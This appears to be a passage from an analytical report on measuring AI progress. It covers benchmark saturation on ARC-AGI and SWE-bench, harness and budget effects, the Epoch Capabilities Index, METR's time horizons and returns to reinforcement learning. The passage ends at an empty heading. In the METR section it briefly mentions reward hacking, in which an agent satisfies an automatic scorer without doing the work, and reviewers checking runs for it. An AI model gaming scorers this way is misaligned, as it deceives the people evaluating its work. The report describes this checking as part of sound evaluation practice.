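ARC-AGI-2 consists of visual puzzles in which the solver must infer a rule from a few examples. Its maker, the ARC Prize Foundation, runs a yearly contest on a private set of them. According to Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, the winning score rose from 24.03% in 2025 to 91.25% in 2026, and four teams passed 85%. The winner's press release, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize*, gives the same score and adds that the system used open-source AI without internet access. Contestants also have a budget of only $50 for 120 tasks, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*. Developers without these limits saturated the benchmark sooner. When ARC-AGI-3 launched, The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* already described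 ARC-AGI-2 as effectively saturated. The most capable systems therefore took about a year to saturate ARC-AGI-2, and low-budget systems took about 20 months.

*ARC-AGI-3* (Henry, Wexler and colleagues, 2026) introduced games in which an AI agent has to explore and work out the goal for itself. Two months after the launch, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. By December, Faisal reports, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led with 81.2% on the foundation's Standard harness, the software that presents the task to a model, stores its notes and carries out its actions.

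The table converts each rise into index points a year, on the assumption that k is 0.15 for every test.

| Benchmark | Earlier score | Later score | Implied index points per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | about 60%, early 2025 | 87.6%, April 2026 | 8 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 13.4%, early 2025 | 44.7%, early 2026 | 11 |
| ARC-AGI-2, contest entries | 24.03%, late 2025 | 91.25%, late 2026 | 23 |
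| ARC-AGI-3, Standard harness | 0.43%, May 2026 | 81.2%, December 2026 | 79 |

The top two rows would suggest a slowdown from the usual 15 points a year, and the bottom row would mean progress was about five times as fast. These periods overlap only partly, but no plausible change in the general pace could produce such a range. The tests must differ in spread, in the skills they measure, or in how hard developers worked on them. The ARC-AGI-2 result alone is consistent with either acceleration or a steady pace. Its 23 points a year are close to what the earlier illustrative table predicted if efficiency progress doubled in speed, but with a k of 0.23 the same scores would give the usual 15 points a year.

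### Older benchmarks and a wider sample

Benchmarks saturated long before AI could help much with research. *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* notes that language models had beaten people at a reading comprehension benchmark by 2018, when they were still useless for most tasks. MMLU, a large multiple-choice test of academic knowledge published in 2020, saturated in about four years. Since 2024, according to Understanding AI, frontier models have all scored between 88% and 93% on it, and the differences could be noise.

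Gains within a single year also varied widely between benchmarks. Business Data Solutions lists rises in 2024 of 67.3 percentage points on SWE-bench, 48.9 on the science test GPQA and 18.8 on MMMU, which combines text and images. Tests that saturate slowly attract less attention, and a list of famous benchmarks that saturated within months leaves them out. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives one example, in which the best model read analogue clocks correctly 50.1% of the time, compared with 90.1% for people.

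*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel et al., 2026) examined a broader sample of 60 text benchmarks and found 29 highly saturated, including 42.9% of those released within the past two years and 54.5% of those more than five years old. If every benchmark lasted about equally long, the share would rise much more steeply with age, so lifetimes evidently vary a great deal from one design to another. However, the difference between the age groups was not statistically significant, and the study included only benchmarks with current leaderboards, so many old tests that fell out of use early are probably missing.

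The figure of 29 also depends on how Akhtar and colleagues measure saturation. They divide the gap between the best and fifth-best scores by its standard error to get a ratio R. Their saturation index is exp(−R²), which is close to 1 when the gap is small compared with the standard error. To stop very large tests from dominating, they calculate the standard error as if a test with n problems had only √n.

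For SWE-bench Verified, this means treating 500 problems as about 22. Live in the Future reports a gap of 7.4 percentage points between the benchmark's best and fifth-best models, which gives an index of 0.63, or moderate saturation. If all 500 problems are counted, the same gap gives an index of almost zero. When the researchers used the full test sizes, only 18.3% of benchmarks stayed in the same category, although their ranking hardly changed. The conclusions about which kinds of test saturate more are therefore firmer than the claim that nearly half of the benchmarks have saturated.

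### What else shortens a benchmark's life

Benchmark designers usually look for problems that current models fail but future models might solve. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes how this can make the rate of saturation misleading. If AI progress slowed while each new benchmark was only slightly harder than the last and had a narrower spread of difficulty, benchmarks could keep saturating at the same pace. Much harder benchmarks with a wider spread of difficulty could likewise hide a real acceleration.

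The ARC tests partly avoid this problem because their designers check the difficulty on people. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that between 2 and 10 members of the public tried each ARC-AGI-2 task, and at least two people solved each one. People can also solve all the ARC-AGI-3 games. These results give both tests a human reference point, but they don't determine how difficulty is spread for AI. If most of the games depend on the same missing skill, such as remembering what an earlier move did, a model that learns it may suddenly solve nearly all of them.

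#### Training for the test and leaked problems

Laboratories can train models on problems that resemble those in a popular benchmark without seeing the real ones. Faisal mentions a model with 76 million parameters, tiny by current standards, that was trained from scratch and scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2. That is higher than the winning score a year earlier, although the public and private leaderboards use different puzzles. A model this small has little general ability, so most of its success must come from specialised training.

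Leaked answers distort scores most when a test is new. A model that could solve only 1% of the problems without the leak, but has memorised the answers to a fifth of them, will score about 21%. With k at 0.15, the formula would convert that increase into 22 points of extra capability, or nearly a year and a half of progress. The same leak would add less than 3 points for a model that could already solve half the problems.

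Akhtar and colleagues found no meaningful difference in saturation between public and private benchmarks, but only four of their 60 benchmarks were private, which is too few to show that secrecy doesn't slow saturation. Secrecy also can't prevent laboratories from training models on similar problems.

#### Better harnesses and larger budgets

On 29 July 2026, OpenAI published *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*. One setting let GPT-5.6 Sol keep its earlier reasoning, and the other compressed long histories to fit its context window. In one game, no frontier model had got past the first level with the official harness, but GPT-5.6 Sol finished all six levels with OpenAI's harness.

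The foundation later tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% with the Standard harness, which carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep, and 99.9% with a Provider Adapter harness, which also preserves its reasoning between moves. Faisal reports that in December the gap was larger for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, which scored 49.8% and 97.5%. With k at 0.15, changing Argon's harness looks like a gain of 24 index points, or more than a year and a half of progress, even though the model is the same.

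ARC-AGI-3 can therefore be saturated or unsaturated depending on the harness. Gemini 4 Argon and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra are 2.5 points apart with the adapter, but about 20 points apart with the Standard harness. The models also improved enormously, since the best score in the foundation's own tests without the adapter rose from 0.43% in May to 62.7% in September. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) therefore goes too far in its headline. Better harnesses are real software progress too, but an analyst who compares an early score from a basic harness with a later one from an advanced harness cannot attribute the gain to the model alone.

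Something similar had already happened with ARC-AGI-2. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* describes a system from the company Poetiq that used GPT-5.2 to write a program for each puzzle, run it, correct its errors and combine several attempts. More attempts usually cost more, so a score may rise because testers spend more on each problem. This is one reason frontier benchmark runs have become expensive.

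Spending and performance do not always rise together. With the Standard harness, GPT-6 Astra scored 38.6% for about $48,000 at medium reasoning effort and 62.7% for about $26,000 at the highest setting, because it needed fewer moves to finish the games. A spending limit can still determine when a benchmark saturates. ARC Prize's leaderboard notes mention a $10,000 limit for the systems shown, which would have excluded both runs.

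### Faulty problems at the top of the curve

When some of a test's answer checks reject correct solutions, a model cannot earn 100% by solving the problems properly. If c is the highest score that correct solutions can earn, the formula becomes:

score = c / (1 + exp(−k(C − D)))

If c is 90%, a model that scores 85% has solved about 94% of the sound problems. The original formula, with k at 0.15, ignores the faults and places the model about 7 index points too low, or half a year of progress. The error grows as scores approach the ceiling, so steady improvement can look like a slowdown just before saturation. When designers later remove the faulty problems, the score jumps even though the model hasn't changed.

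Faults can also reward memorisation. Akhtar and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding that many of the SWE-bench Verified tasks that models often fail have tests that reject working solutions. OpenAI also found that scores increasingly reflect whether a model saw the relevant software projects during training. A model that remembers the original programmer's fix can pass a test that rejects correct but different fixes. A score above c therefore suggests leaked answers rather than exceptional skill.

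Akhtar and colleagues found documented quality faults, including wrong answers and leaked problems, in 40 of the 60 benchmarks they studied. The faulty benchmarks were more saturated than the others, but they were also about 20 months older on average, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the faults from the effect of age.

### How well saturation speed separates the views

Fast saturation is good evidence that AI progress has not stopped completely. ARC-AGI-3 scores on the Standard harness rose so much between May and December 2026 that at least some of the skills the benchmark tests must have improved. Specialised training may account for part of the gain, so the result is weaker evidence of improvement in general abilities.

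Saturation speed is much weaker evidence for distinguishing a steady pace from an acceleration. If k is 0.15, the climb from 10% to 90% takes about 23 months at 15 index points a year and about 16 months at 22.6. If the climb takes 16 months, as the faster pace predicts, but the analyst's estimate of k has a standard deviation of a factor of two, the observation is only about 1.2 times as probable under the faster pace as under the slower one. That would raise the probability of the faster pace from 50% to 54%. Many benchmarks together could provide strong evidence if their errors were independent, but the errors are correlated if designers across the field gradually move to narrower tests or laboratories everywhere adopt better harnesses. Ho and colleagues warn that a series of quickly saturated benchmarks "may thus be somewhat misleading" as a sign of acceleration.

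A fair comparison would use tests built by the same method in different years, each starting equally far beyond the best models of its time and having the same spread of difficulty. The designers would need to measure difficulty without relying on the models they were about to test, for example by recording how long people take on each problem. They could also estimate the spread from models already scored on many other tests, which is one reason for combining benchmarks into an index. They would have to remove faulty problems before the first run, keep the rest private, and hold the harness and the budget per problem fixed.

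Nobody appears to have built such a series. The ARC-AGI-2 contest comes closest to holding conditions steady, since it uses private puzzles and a small compute budget. But it covers only one test, and contestants can build on code published by earlier winners. Later ARC tests don't extend the comparison because they measure different things. ARC-AGI-3 replaced static puzzles with interactive games, and ARC-AGI-4, planned for early 2027, is meant to test inventing new ideas. Akhtar and colleagues leave the study of benchmarks over time to future work, and Epoch AI says its analysis of acceleration is limited mainly by the shortage of tests that cover a long enough run of models.

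## Trends in combined measures of capability

The two main combined measures of capability, the Epoch Capabilities Index and METR's 50% time horizon, both rose faster from 2024. Epoch's public index then kept rising at roughly the same pace through the first half of 2026, while METR's tasks became too easy to measure the newest models.

### How the ECI joins benchmarks together

The index starts from a table of models' benchmark scores. Most of its cells are empty because nobody runs every model on every test. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. They left out models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks because these share too few tests with other models to be compared reliably.

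They then assume that the S-shaped curve described in the previous section holds for every benchmark. A program adjusts every model's capability C and every benchmark's difficulty D and steepness k together until the predicted scores are as close as possible to the real ones. A small penalty on large values discourages extreme estimates.

This method can compare models that never took the same test. Suppose k is 0.15 on two benchmarks. On the easier one, model X scores 50% and model Y scores 88%, which puts Y about 13 points above X on the combined scale. On the harder one, Y scores 27% and model Z scores 50%, which puts Z about 7 points above Y and therefore about 20 points above X. With real data, the program must also estimate k for each benchmark, which requires results on that benchmark from several models of different strength.

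The predictions stay the same if you add 10 to every C and D, or if you double every C and D and halve every k, so the scale's zero and unit must be chosen. Ho and colleagues set them by giving WinoGrande, an older test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a steepness of 1. The public ECI instead uses the two fixed models mentioned earlier, and one of Ho and colleagues' units equals about 24 ECI points. Globaia, a website that charts the index, notes that Epoch AI refits everything as new results arrive, so the scores of old models can shift by a few points. A trend can therefore change slightly even when no new model has set a record.

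A single number also can't show differences between skills. Claude models scored higher on SWE-bench Verified than their overall capability predicted, and lower on GeoBench, a benchmark that uses images. If developers concentrate on the skills that most benchmarks test, the index will overstate their progress elsewhere. Ho and colleagues tested for this by comparing benchmarks that AI companies quote in their announcements with benchmarks they don't. Models' estimated capability was 0.12 units higher on the quoted benchmarks, equivalent to less than three months of progress, and the difference was not statistically significant. They also refitted the index 100 times on random selections of benchmarks. The yearly gain was between 0.43 and 0.64 units in 95% of the fits, compared with 0.55 on the full set.

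### How METR fits a time horizon

METR's current suite, Time Horizon 1.1, has 228 tasks. For most of them, METR uses timed attempts by skilled professionals and takes the geometric mean of the times of the successful ones, so one very slow attempt has less influence than it would in an ordinary average.

An AI agent then gets six separate runs at each task. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, reviewers check suspicious runs for reward hacking, in which an agent satisfies the automatic scorer without doing the work. METR fits the following curve to the results for each model:

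log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log2(t)

Here p is the probability of success on a task that takes a person t minutes. A more capable model has a higher α, and β measures how fast p falls as tasks get longer. When p is one half, the left side is zero, so the 50% time horizon is 2^(α/β) minutes.

The slope β affects the time horizon at any success rate other than 50%. For a model with a 50% time horizon of two hours and a β of 0.6, the formula gives an 80% time horizon of about 24 minutes.

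A model with a 50% success rate on tasks of a given length can succeed consistently on some of them and fail consistently on others. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR reports that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Repeated runs on one task therefore add less information than runs on new tasks.

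The human times are less reliable for long tasks than for short ones. When METR released the suite in January 2026, it had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and the other 26 times were expert estimates. If those estimates were all 50% too high, the measured time horizons of models strong enough to attempt those tasks would be too long, and growth would look faster than it was.

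### Epoch AI's test for acceleration

In the April 2026 study from the first section, Epoch AI tested both of these measures and two indexes it built for the purpose. One combines results on individual mathematics questions from several tests, including FrontierMath. The other is based on WeirdML V2, a benchmark that gives models five attempts to submit working code for an unusual machine-learning problem.

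| Measure | Latest data in the first fit | Strong evidence of acceleration? |
|---|---|---|
| ECI | June 2024 | Yes |
| Log of METR's 50% time horizon | January 2024 | Yes |
| Mathematics index | September 2024 | Yes |
| WeirdML V2 index | January 2025 | No |

The candidate curves are the straight line, the pair of lines and the hyperbola described in the first section, plus a line that may bend once, a line whose slope rises logarithmically, a quadratic, a power law and an exponential.

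Epoch AI compared the curves' forecasts on the ECI by fitting each curve to models released up to June 2024 and predicting the scores of later ones. It then added the later observations one at a time, refitting the curves and making new predictions after each. It had decided beforehand to rank the curves mainly by their errors over the first six months of each forecast. It also repeated the comparison with observations removed to check whether the ranking depended on a single model.

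Frequent releases can produce another false signal. A company that splits one advance into five small releases adds five points to a chart without making faster progress. Epoch AI therefore prepared the data in four ways, one of which draws a straight line between successive records and gives every day equal weight. The main conclusions were the same in all four.

Separate lines for reasoning and other models gave the best forecasts on the three measures that accelerated, but a single straight line did best on WeirdML V2. Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on tasks like WeirdML's, which allow few attempts and no outside tools. It also notes that the WeirdML data cover only about a year before reasoning models appeared, which makes a change of slope hard to detect. The lack of acceleration on WeirdML is weak evidence that progress held steady elsewhere.

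The three positive results are also less independent than they look. The mathematics index and Ho and colleagues' index both include FrontierMath, MATH Level 5 and a mock version of the AIME mathematics contest. METR's software tasks, like the mathematics problems, have answers that a computer can check. The study is strong evidence that progress sped up in mathematics and programming, but it doesn't show whether the same happened in work that is harder to check.

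### The public index since 2024

In a later update, Epoch AI estimated that the frontier had risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. The first rate is 2.3 times the second, somewhat more than the ratio of 1.9 Epoch AI found when it compared the whole frontier before and after April 2024.

Both ratios depend on a slow starting period that GPT-4 partly created. In Epoch AI's table, GPT-4 scores 126.2 in March 2023, and Claude 3 Opus scores 126.5 almost a year later. A baseline that starts with GPT-4 therefore begins with a year of almost no progress, whereas an earlier start would include the jump to GPT-4. For its pre-break estimate of 8 points a year, Epoch AI extended its data back to December 2021, but it warns that scores from before 2023 are very uncertain.

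Growth in the record ECI score did not clearly accelerate further in the first half of 2026. The record rose from 136.6 for o1-mini in September 2024 to 155.1 for GPT-5.2 Pro in December 2025, or 14.8 points a year. It then rose at 15.0 points a year, reaching 162.5 with Claude Fable 5 by 9 June 2026. Growth since GPT-5 in August 2025, at 14.9 points a year, also fits the forecast that Ho and colleagues made that autumn. Their trend converts to about 13 ECI points a year, with a range from 11 to 16.

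Half a year is a short time for such a comparison. The pace since December is 18 points a year if the calculation stops at GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026, but below 12 if it runs to 2 August, by which time no newer model in the table had beaten Claude Fable 5. The scores are also uncertain. Epoch AI's 90% intervals extend about 2 points either side of GPT-5.2 Pro's score and about 3 either side of Claude Fable 5's. If the two errors are independent, the true pace between those models could be from 7 to 23 points a year.

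In the first section's illustrative table, the predicted gain was 14.8 points a year on the starting trend and 22.6 if efficiency progress doubled in speed. Given these errors, the observed gain is about 3.5 times as probable under the starting trend, so someone who began with even odds would now give the starting trend a 78% chance. That is moderate evidence against a large acceleration among released models. It does not contradict METR's finding of faster progress at Anthropic, because that finding included unreleased models.

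### Why METR's doubling time depends on the starting year

METR's January 2026 table gives three doubling times for the same measure. The last column below extends each trend for one year from Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, which then had an estimated time horizon of 320 minutes.

| Data used | Doubling time | Growth per year | Time horizon in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6x | 19 hours |
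| Since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9x | 37 hours |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17x | 93 hours |

A trend fitted over a short window responds faster to a real change, but it includes fewer models, so one unusual release can shift it noticeably. A longer window reduces that effect but mixes the old pace with the new one. METR's 95% interval for the doubling time since 2023 is 107 to 161 days, which excludes the 196-day figure. A constant rate since 2019 is therefore hard to defend, although the earliest points come from only three models that METR tested on its older tasks.

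The windows also overlap. The figure since 2023 includes all the models released since 2024, so dividing one doubling time by another does not give an acceleration factor. Measuring acceleration requires separate periods before and after a break, as in Epoch AI's estimate of a 40% acceleration in October 2024.

The choice of tasks changed the trend nearly as much. On METR's previous suite, the doubling time since 2023 was 165 days. The new suite lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which steepened the line between them. METR thinks the new tasks have a slightly different spread of difficulty. Measured growth since 2023 became about a quarter faster without any change in the models, so a modest acceleration on this measure could come from the tasks alone. In March 2026, METR also corrected a regularisation mistake in its calculations, so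 the January values are not its latest.

#### The sixteen-hour ceiling

METR says its measurements are unreliable above 16 hours. All three forecasts in the table are above that, so METR's tasks can't show which of the three trends continued. METR added the 16-hour warning on 8 May 2026, when it also added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview.

METR's time horizon is the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, and it is hard to estimate when the model fails few of the tasks. If a model still succeeds on 80% of 16-hour tasks, its time horizon is longer than 16 hours, but how much longer depends on β, the slope of the curve relating success to task length. Estimating β as 0.4 instead of 0.6 would more than double the time horizon, from about 79 hours to about 177.

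Longer tasks would help, but building them and timing people on them is expensive. Even after the number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, the 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.5 ran from 170 to 729 minutes. That range covers about two doublings, or six months of progress on the fastest trend in the table.

### How to detect a change of slope

Ho and colleagues look for an acceleration by fitting two straight lines that meet at a break, choosing the break date that leaves the smallest errors. They then divide the slope after the break by the slope before it, and count a ratio above a chosen threshold, such as 2, as a detected acceleration.

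To find out how quickly this method detects a faster pace, the researchers simulated data in which they knew the true pace of progress. In one example, 600 models appear between 2020 and 2030, and capability starts improving twice as fast at the start of 2027. Each model is tested on a quarter of 30 benchmarks, whose difficulty keeps rising at the old rate. The researchers added random noise, calculated benchmark scores, and gave the fitting program only those scores. It detected the faster pace about three months after the change.

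Noise affected detection time the most. Raising it from half to four times the standard level made detection take about four times as long. Detection was 27% faster when every model accelerated than when only a quarter of them did. Surprisingly, a fourfold or eightfold acceleration was only slightly easier to detect than a doubling.

The three-month result depends on several assumptions:

- Capability changes pace abruptly on one date and then follows a new straight line. A gradual change would differ less from the old trend in its first months.
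- New benchmarks get harder at a constant rate, with no sudden shift in how they are designed when the models speed up.
- One number describes each model's ability, so an acceleration confined to programming has no separate place in the simulation.
- Random errors follow a normal distribution. Statistical tests on the real errors gave conflicting answers about this.
- Models arrive steadily, at about 60 a year in the example, and their scores are available as soon as they appear.

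Real data are sparser at the frontier, where the 13 reasoning models that set ECI records between September 2024 and June 2026 arrived about 53 days apart on average. Three months would therefore usually bring only one or two more. After three months at double speed, the index would be about 3 points above its old trend, which is about as far as the 90% interval for Claude Fable 5 extends in each direction. Three months is thus closer to a best case than to the typical time needed to detect such a speedup with the public index.

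False alarms limit the value of an early detection even more. Their rate averages 38%, as mentioned in the first section, but ranges from 14% to 54% depending on noise and on how long the analyst watches. At the average rate, even if the method caught every real doubling, an alarm would be only about 2.6 times as likely with a doubling as without one. It would raise a 50% estimate of the chance of a doubling to 72%, and a 20% estimate to only 40%.

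When Ho and colleagues ran the method on real scores, it placed a break in April 2024 and estimated a ratio of 1.95. Their threshold was 2, so the largest known change in the record did not count as a detection. A fixed threshold discards information in the estimated ratio, so a graph showing the probability of each possible ratio would be more useful to a forecaster than a yes-or-no result.

### The October 2026 reanalysis of METR's data

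METR's curve assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) tested this assumption in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, using METR's 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. They replaced the straight line between the logarithm of human time and difficulty with a curve whose steepness can vary.

The curve was nearly flat between about 2 and 30 minutes, meaning that a task that takes a person half an hour was hardly more difficult for AI systems than one that takes a few minutes. Outside that range, the curve was close to METR's straight line. Moving from a 3-minute to a 30-minute time horizon therefore takes much less improvement than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

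To compare their models with METR's approach, Nguyen and Fithian divided the tasks into five groups of related problems and predicted the results in each group from the other four. On average, their two models predicted better than METR's approach by all 12 scores they used. Most of the improvement came from AI systems with time horizons between 2 and 15 minutes. For the strongest systems, the old and new curves nearly coincide, so the reanalysis barely changes estimates of recent progress.

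They also found that repeated runs in METR's data provide less information than independent runs would. An AI system's runs at a task all succeeded or all failed 83% of the time, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent. Their second model therefore gives less weight to repeated runs.

The flat stretch does not seem to explain the acceleration of 2024, although the frontier crossed this range just as progress seemed to speed up. GPT-4's time horizon was under 4 minutes in METR's January table, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's was an hour. METR's method cannot capture the flat stretch because it fits a straight line through the whole range of tasks. After rescaling, its published values almost exactly match estimates of each system's general ability on the suite (R² of 0.996, where 1 would be perfect agreement). Those estimates do not assume that difficulty rises in a straight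 line with human time.

METR's chart is therefore a better record of ability on its tasks than of literal task length. The flat stretch is unlikely to have caused the chart's 2024 acceleration, because the general ability scores follow nearly the same path. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential trend. Their main warning is that longer tasks may also have flat or steep stretches. A steep stretch would slow the future growth of true time horizons even if AI systems kept improving at the same pace, and a flat one would speed it up.

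### Do equal steps mean equal progress?

For both measures, a claim of acceleration makes sense only if a one-point gain represents the same increase in capability near the top of the scale as near the bottom. Nobody has an independent way to check this.

Suppose that four successive models score 130, 140, 150 and 160. Subtracting 100 from each score and squaring the result gives 900, 1,600, 2,500 and 3,600, so the gains grow from 700 to 900 to 1,100. Taking the square root instead would make the gains shrink. All three scales rank the models identically, but the first shows steady progress, the second acceleration and the third a slowdown.

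The ECI's scale is only partly arbitrary, because its scores must fit the same S-shaped curve on dozens of benchmarks at once, and squaring them would spoil that fit. But the intervals between scores are then only as reliable as the assumption about the curve. Ho and colleagues replaced the S-curve with a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%, and it predicted benchmark scores about equally well. The data therefore don't show which shape is right, though both probably give a similar broad trend. If each benchmark could have a curve of its own shape, only the ranking of the models would be reliable.

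Measuring capability in minutes still requires a choice of scale, even though minutes have a real zero and a fixed length. METR's January table lists a time horizon of 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 121 minutes for o3, which was released seven weeks later. Measured in minutes, those seven weeks brought more progress than all earlier AI progress combined. Taking logarithms removes this odd result, but using a logarithm is also a choice of scale.

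High test scores may also not mean that an AI system is useful. According to METR's *Notes*, researchers found in March 2026 that software maintainers would reject roughly half of recent AI agents' solutions that pass the SWE-bench Verified tests. An index built from such scores could rise faster or more slowly than the value of the agents' work, and the gap could change from year to year.

#### Could both measures share one error?

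When people doubt either the ECI or METR's time horizon, the usual reply is that the two measures agree. Ho and colleagues found that their capability scores account for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon. But both measures rely on S-shaped curves and draw heavily on programming, and what they tested in practice changed at about the same time.

More than half of the benchmarks Ho and colleagues list came out in or after April 2024, the month of the break in their index. Many of the new ones test long or multi-step work, which suits reasoning models. If these benchmarks have a narrower spread of difficulty than the index assumes, the index will exaggerate gains on them, just as a narrow spread makes a single benchmark saturate sooner.

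METR's suite could produce a similar bend because it combines very short tasks with much longer ones. If a task has 20 steps that must all succeed, an agent that gets each step right 95% of the time completes the task 36% of the time. At 97.5% per step, it succeeds 60% of the time. The same improvement raises success on a one-step task by only 2.5 percentage points. Long tasks may therefore separate models more sharply, so steady improvement could look like acceleration once frontier models begin to complete them.

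Both versions have good replies. The ECI estimates a separate steepness for each benchmark, which should remove much of the distortion, although the penalty on large values pulls steep estimates down. METR gives each model it tests the same suite, so new tests cannot enter partway through the series. The reanalysis also shows that the trend holds without the assumption about human time. But it still uses one steepness for all tasks, so it does not rule out an error from joining short tasks to long ones. If reasoning models did improve most at long, multi-step work, tests of that work recorded real progress, even if they made it look more general than it was.

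The agreement between the two measures is weaker evidence of acceleration if they may share an error. Suppose that each measure has a 90% chance of bending upwards if progress has sped up, and a 30% chance if it has not. If the measures are independent, both are nine times as likely to bend under acceleration, which would raise a 50% probability of acceleration to 90%. If a common cause makes them bend together or not at all, they are only three times as likely to bend under acceleration, and the probability would rise to 75%. A third index built from the same kinds of test would add little evidence, but a measure with different weaknesses, such as the computing power needed to reach a fixed score, would add more.

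## How much capability each unit of compute buys

A capability index can keep rising just because developers use more compute for each new model, so whether progress is getting easier or harder also depends on how much capability each extra unit of compute adds. Developers use compute at three stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of text. In reinforcement learning, it attempts problems and a scoring program rewards its successes. In inference, the finished model computes its answers.

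### Scaling laws

A scaling law is a formula that predicts how a model's errors shrink as compute grows. Researchers fit it to training runs of different sizes. For pretraining, the error measures how badly a model predicts the next word, and the formula looks like this:

error = irreducible error + constant × compute^(−α)

Part of a language model's prediction error is irreducible, because a writer could always have chosen a different word. The rest is reducible, and the exponent α (alpha) determines how fast it falls as compute grows. In the early scaling law that Ord cites, α is 0.05, so ten times the compute cuts the reducible error by about 11% (1 − 10^(−0.05)). Each further tenfold increase removes about 11% of what is left, so a thousandfold increase removes about 29% in total.

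The formula doesn't predict what a model will be able to do when its error falls. The error is an average over all kinds of text, and any particular skill matters for only a small part of that text. Suppose one word in 10,000 is the answer to a sum, and a model that used to guess these answers learns to calculate them. If its error on each one drops from 5 units to 0, the average falls by 0.0005 units, which is too little to notice on a chart. The average can also fall visibly because a model has memorised thousands of rare names, which may make it hardly more useful.

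Pass-or-fail scoring can also make measured ability rise unevenly. A model's solutions may get steadily closer to correct while its score stays near zero. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) cites two earlier studies that found an S-shaped relationship between benchmark scores and the logarithm of training compute. Scores on such a curve rise slowly, then quickly, then level off as the benchmark saturates, so steady gains from compute can appear very uneven on any one test.

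### Pretraining, and the case of GPT-5

Ho and colleagues estimated that each tenfold increase in compute adds roughly 9 to 11 ECI points, which is still the most useful public figure for training as a whole. At 10 points per tenfold increase, doubling the compute adds 3 points, or about two and a half months of progress at the recent pace. The estimate assumes that methods stay the same, but they usually differ between real models.

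OpenAI's GPT-5 was more capable than GPT-4.5, released earlier in 2025, but Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 used less training compute. Comparing only these two models would wrongly suggest that more compute makes models worse.

OpenAI produced a better model with less training compute by spending more of it on reinforcement learning, which had used only a small part of the training budget and brought very large gains when expanded. With a limited supply of chips, companies got more from expanding reinforcement learning than from a bigger pretraining run. The improvement is not evidence that returns to pretraining had run out. If a developer halves its training compute but uses it six times as efficiently, effective compute triples and the index rises by about 4.8 points.

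The method works only while reinforcement learning takes up a small share of the training budget. Tripling it raises the total by 20% if it takes up 10% of the budget, but doubles the total if it takes up half. Epoch AI therefore thought that reinforcement learning's rapid growth could continue for little more than a year, and predicted that GPT-6 would use more training compute than GPT-4.5. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* adds that GPT-5's smaller pretraining run partly reflected a temporary shortage, since even the richest companies need time to build data centres. OpenAI has since released GPT-6 Astra, but there appears to be no public estimate of its training compute to confirm the prediction.

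### Returns to reinforcement learning

Ord's *How Well Does RL Scale?* estimated these returns in October 2025 from OpenAI's charts. Two of the charts plot the score of o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, on the AIME mathematics contest, one against the compute used for reinforcement learning and the other against the compute used for inference. OpenAI left the numbers off both compute axes, but Ord could see that each covered about a hundredfold range.

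Over that range, extra inference raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while extra reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. The gain from reinforcement learning is half as large on the S-shaped curve, so Ord concludes that developers need about 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning to match the gain from 100 times as much inference. In a later chart, which fits this estimate, the score rose from about 26% to 88% as reinforcement learning increased 10,000-fold from early o1 to o3.

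Ord's comparison of reinforcement learning with pretraining is rougher. Each model from GPT-2 to GPT-4 used about 100 times as much pretraining compute as the one before. Earlier studies suggest that inference compute would have to grow about 1,000-fold for a similar gain. Since reinforcement learning needs twice as many tenfold increases as inference, Ord estimates that its compute would have to grow about 1,000,000-fold, which he calls an educated guess.

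Scaling up reinforcement learning was still good value for companies at first, because they had been doing so little of it. If o1's reinforcement learning added 1% to the cost of pretraining and o3's added 10%, a tenfold increase made training only about 9% more expensive. Once reinforcement learning costs as much as pretraining, the next tenfold increase multiplies the total training cost by 5.5. A chart from xAI suggested that Grok 4 had reached parity between the two in July 2025. Ord expected that other companies might get one more jump from a further tenfold increase, and that further increases would then no longer be cheap.

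The numbers come mostly from one company and one mathematics contest. Ord also has no published figure for how much reinforcement learning GPT-5 received. He notes that o3 needs about three times as many tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) to match GPT-5 on two benchmarks, as he would expect if GPT-5 had ten times as much reinforcement learning. Better pretraining data could have produced the same result. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) calls his framing useful but says the data on reinforcement learning are thin.

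#### The reply from AI Futures

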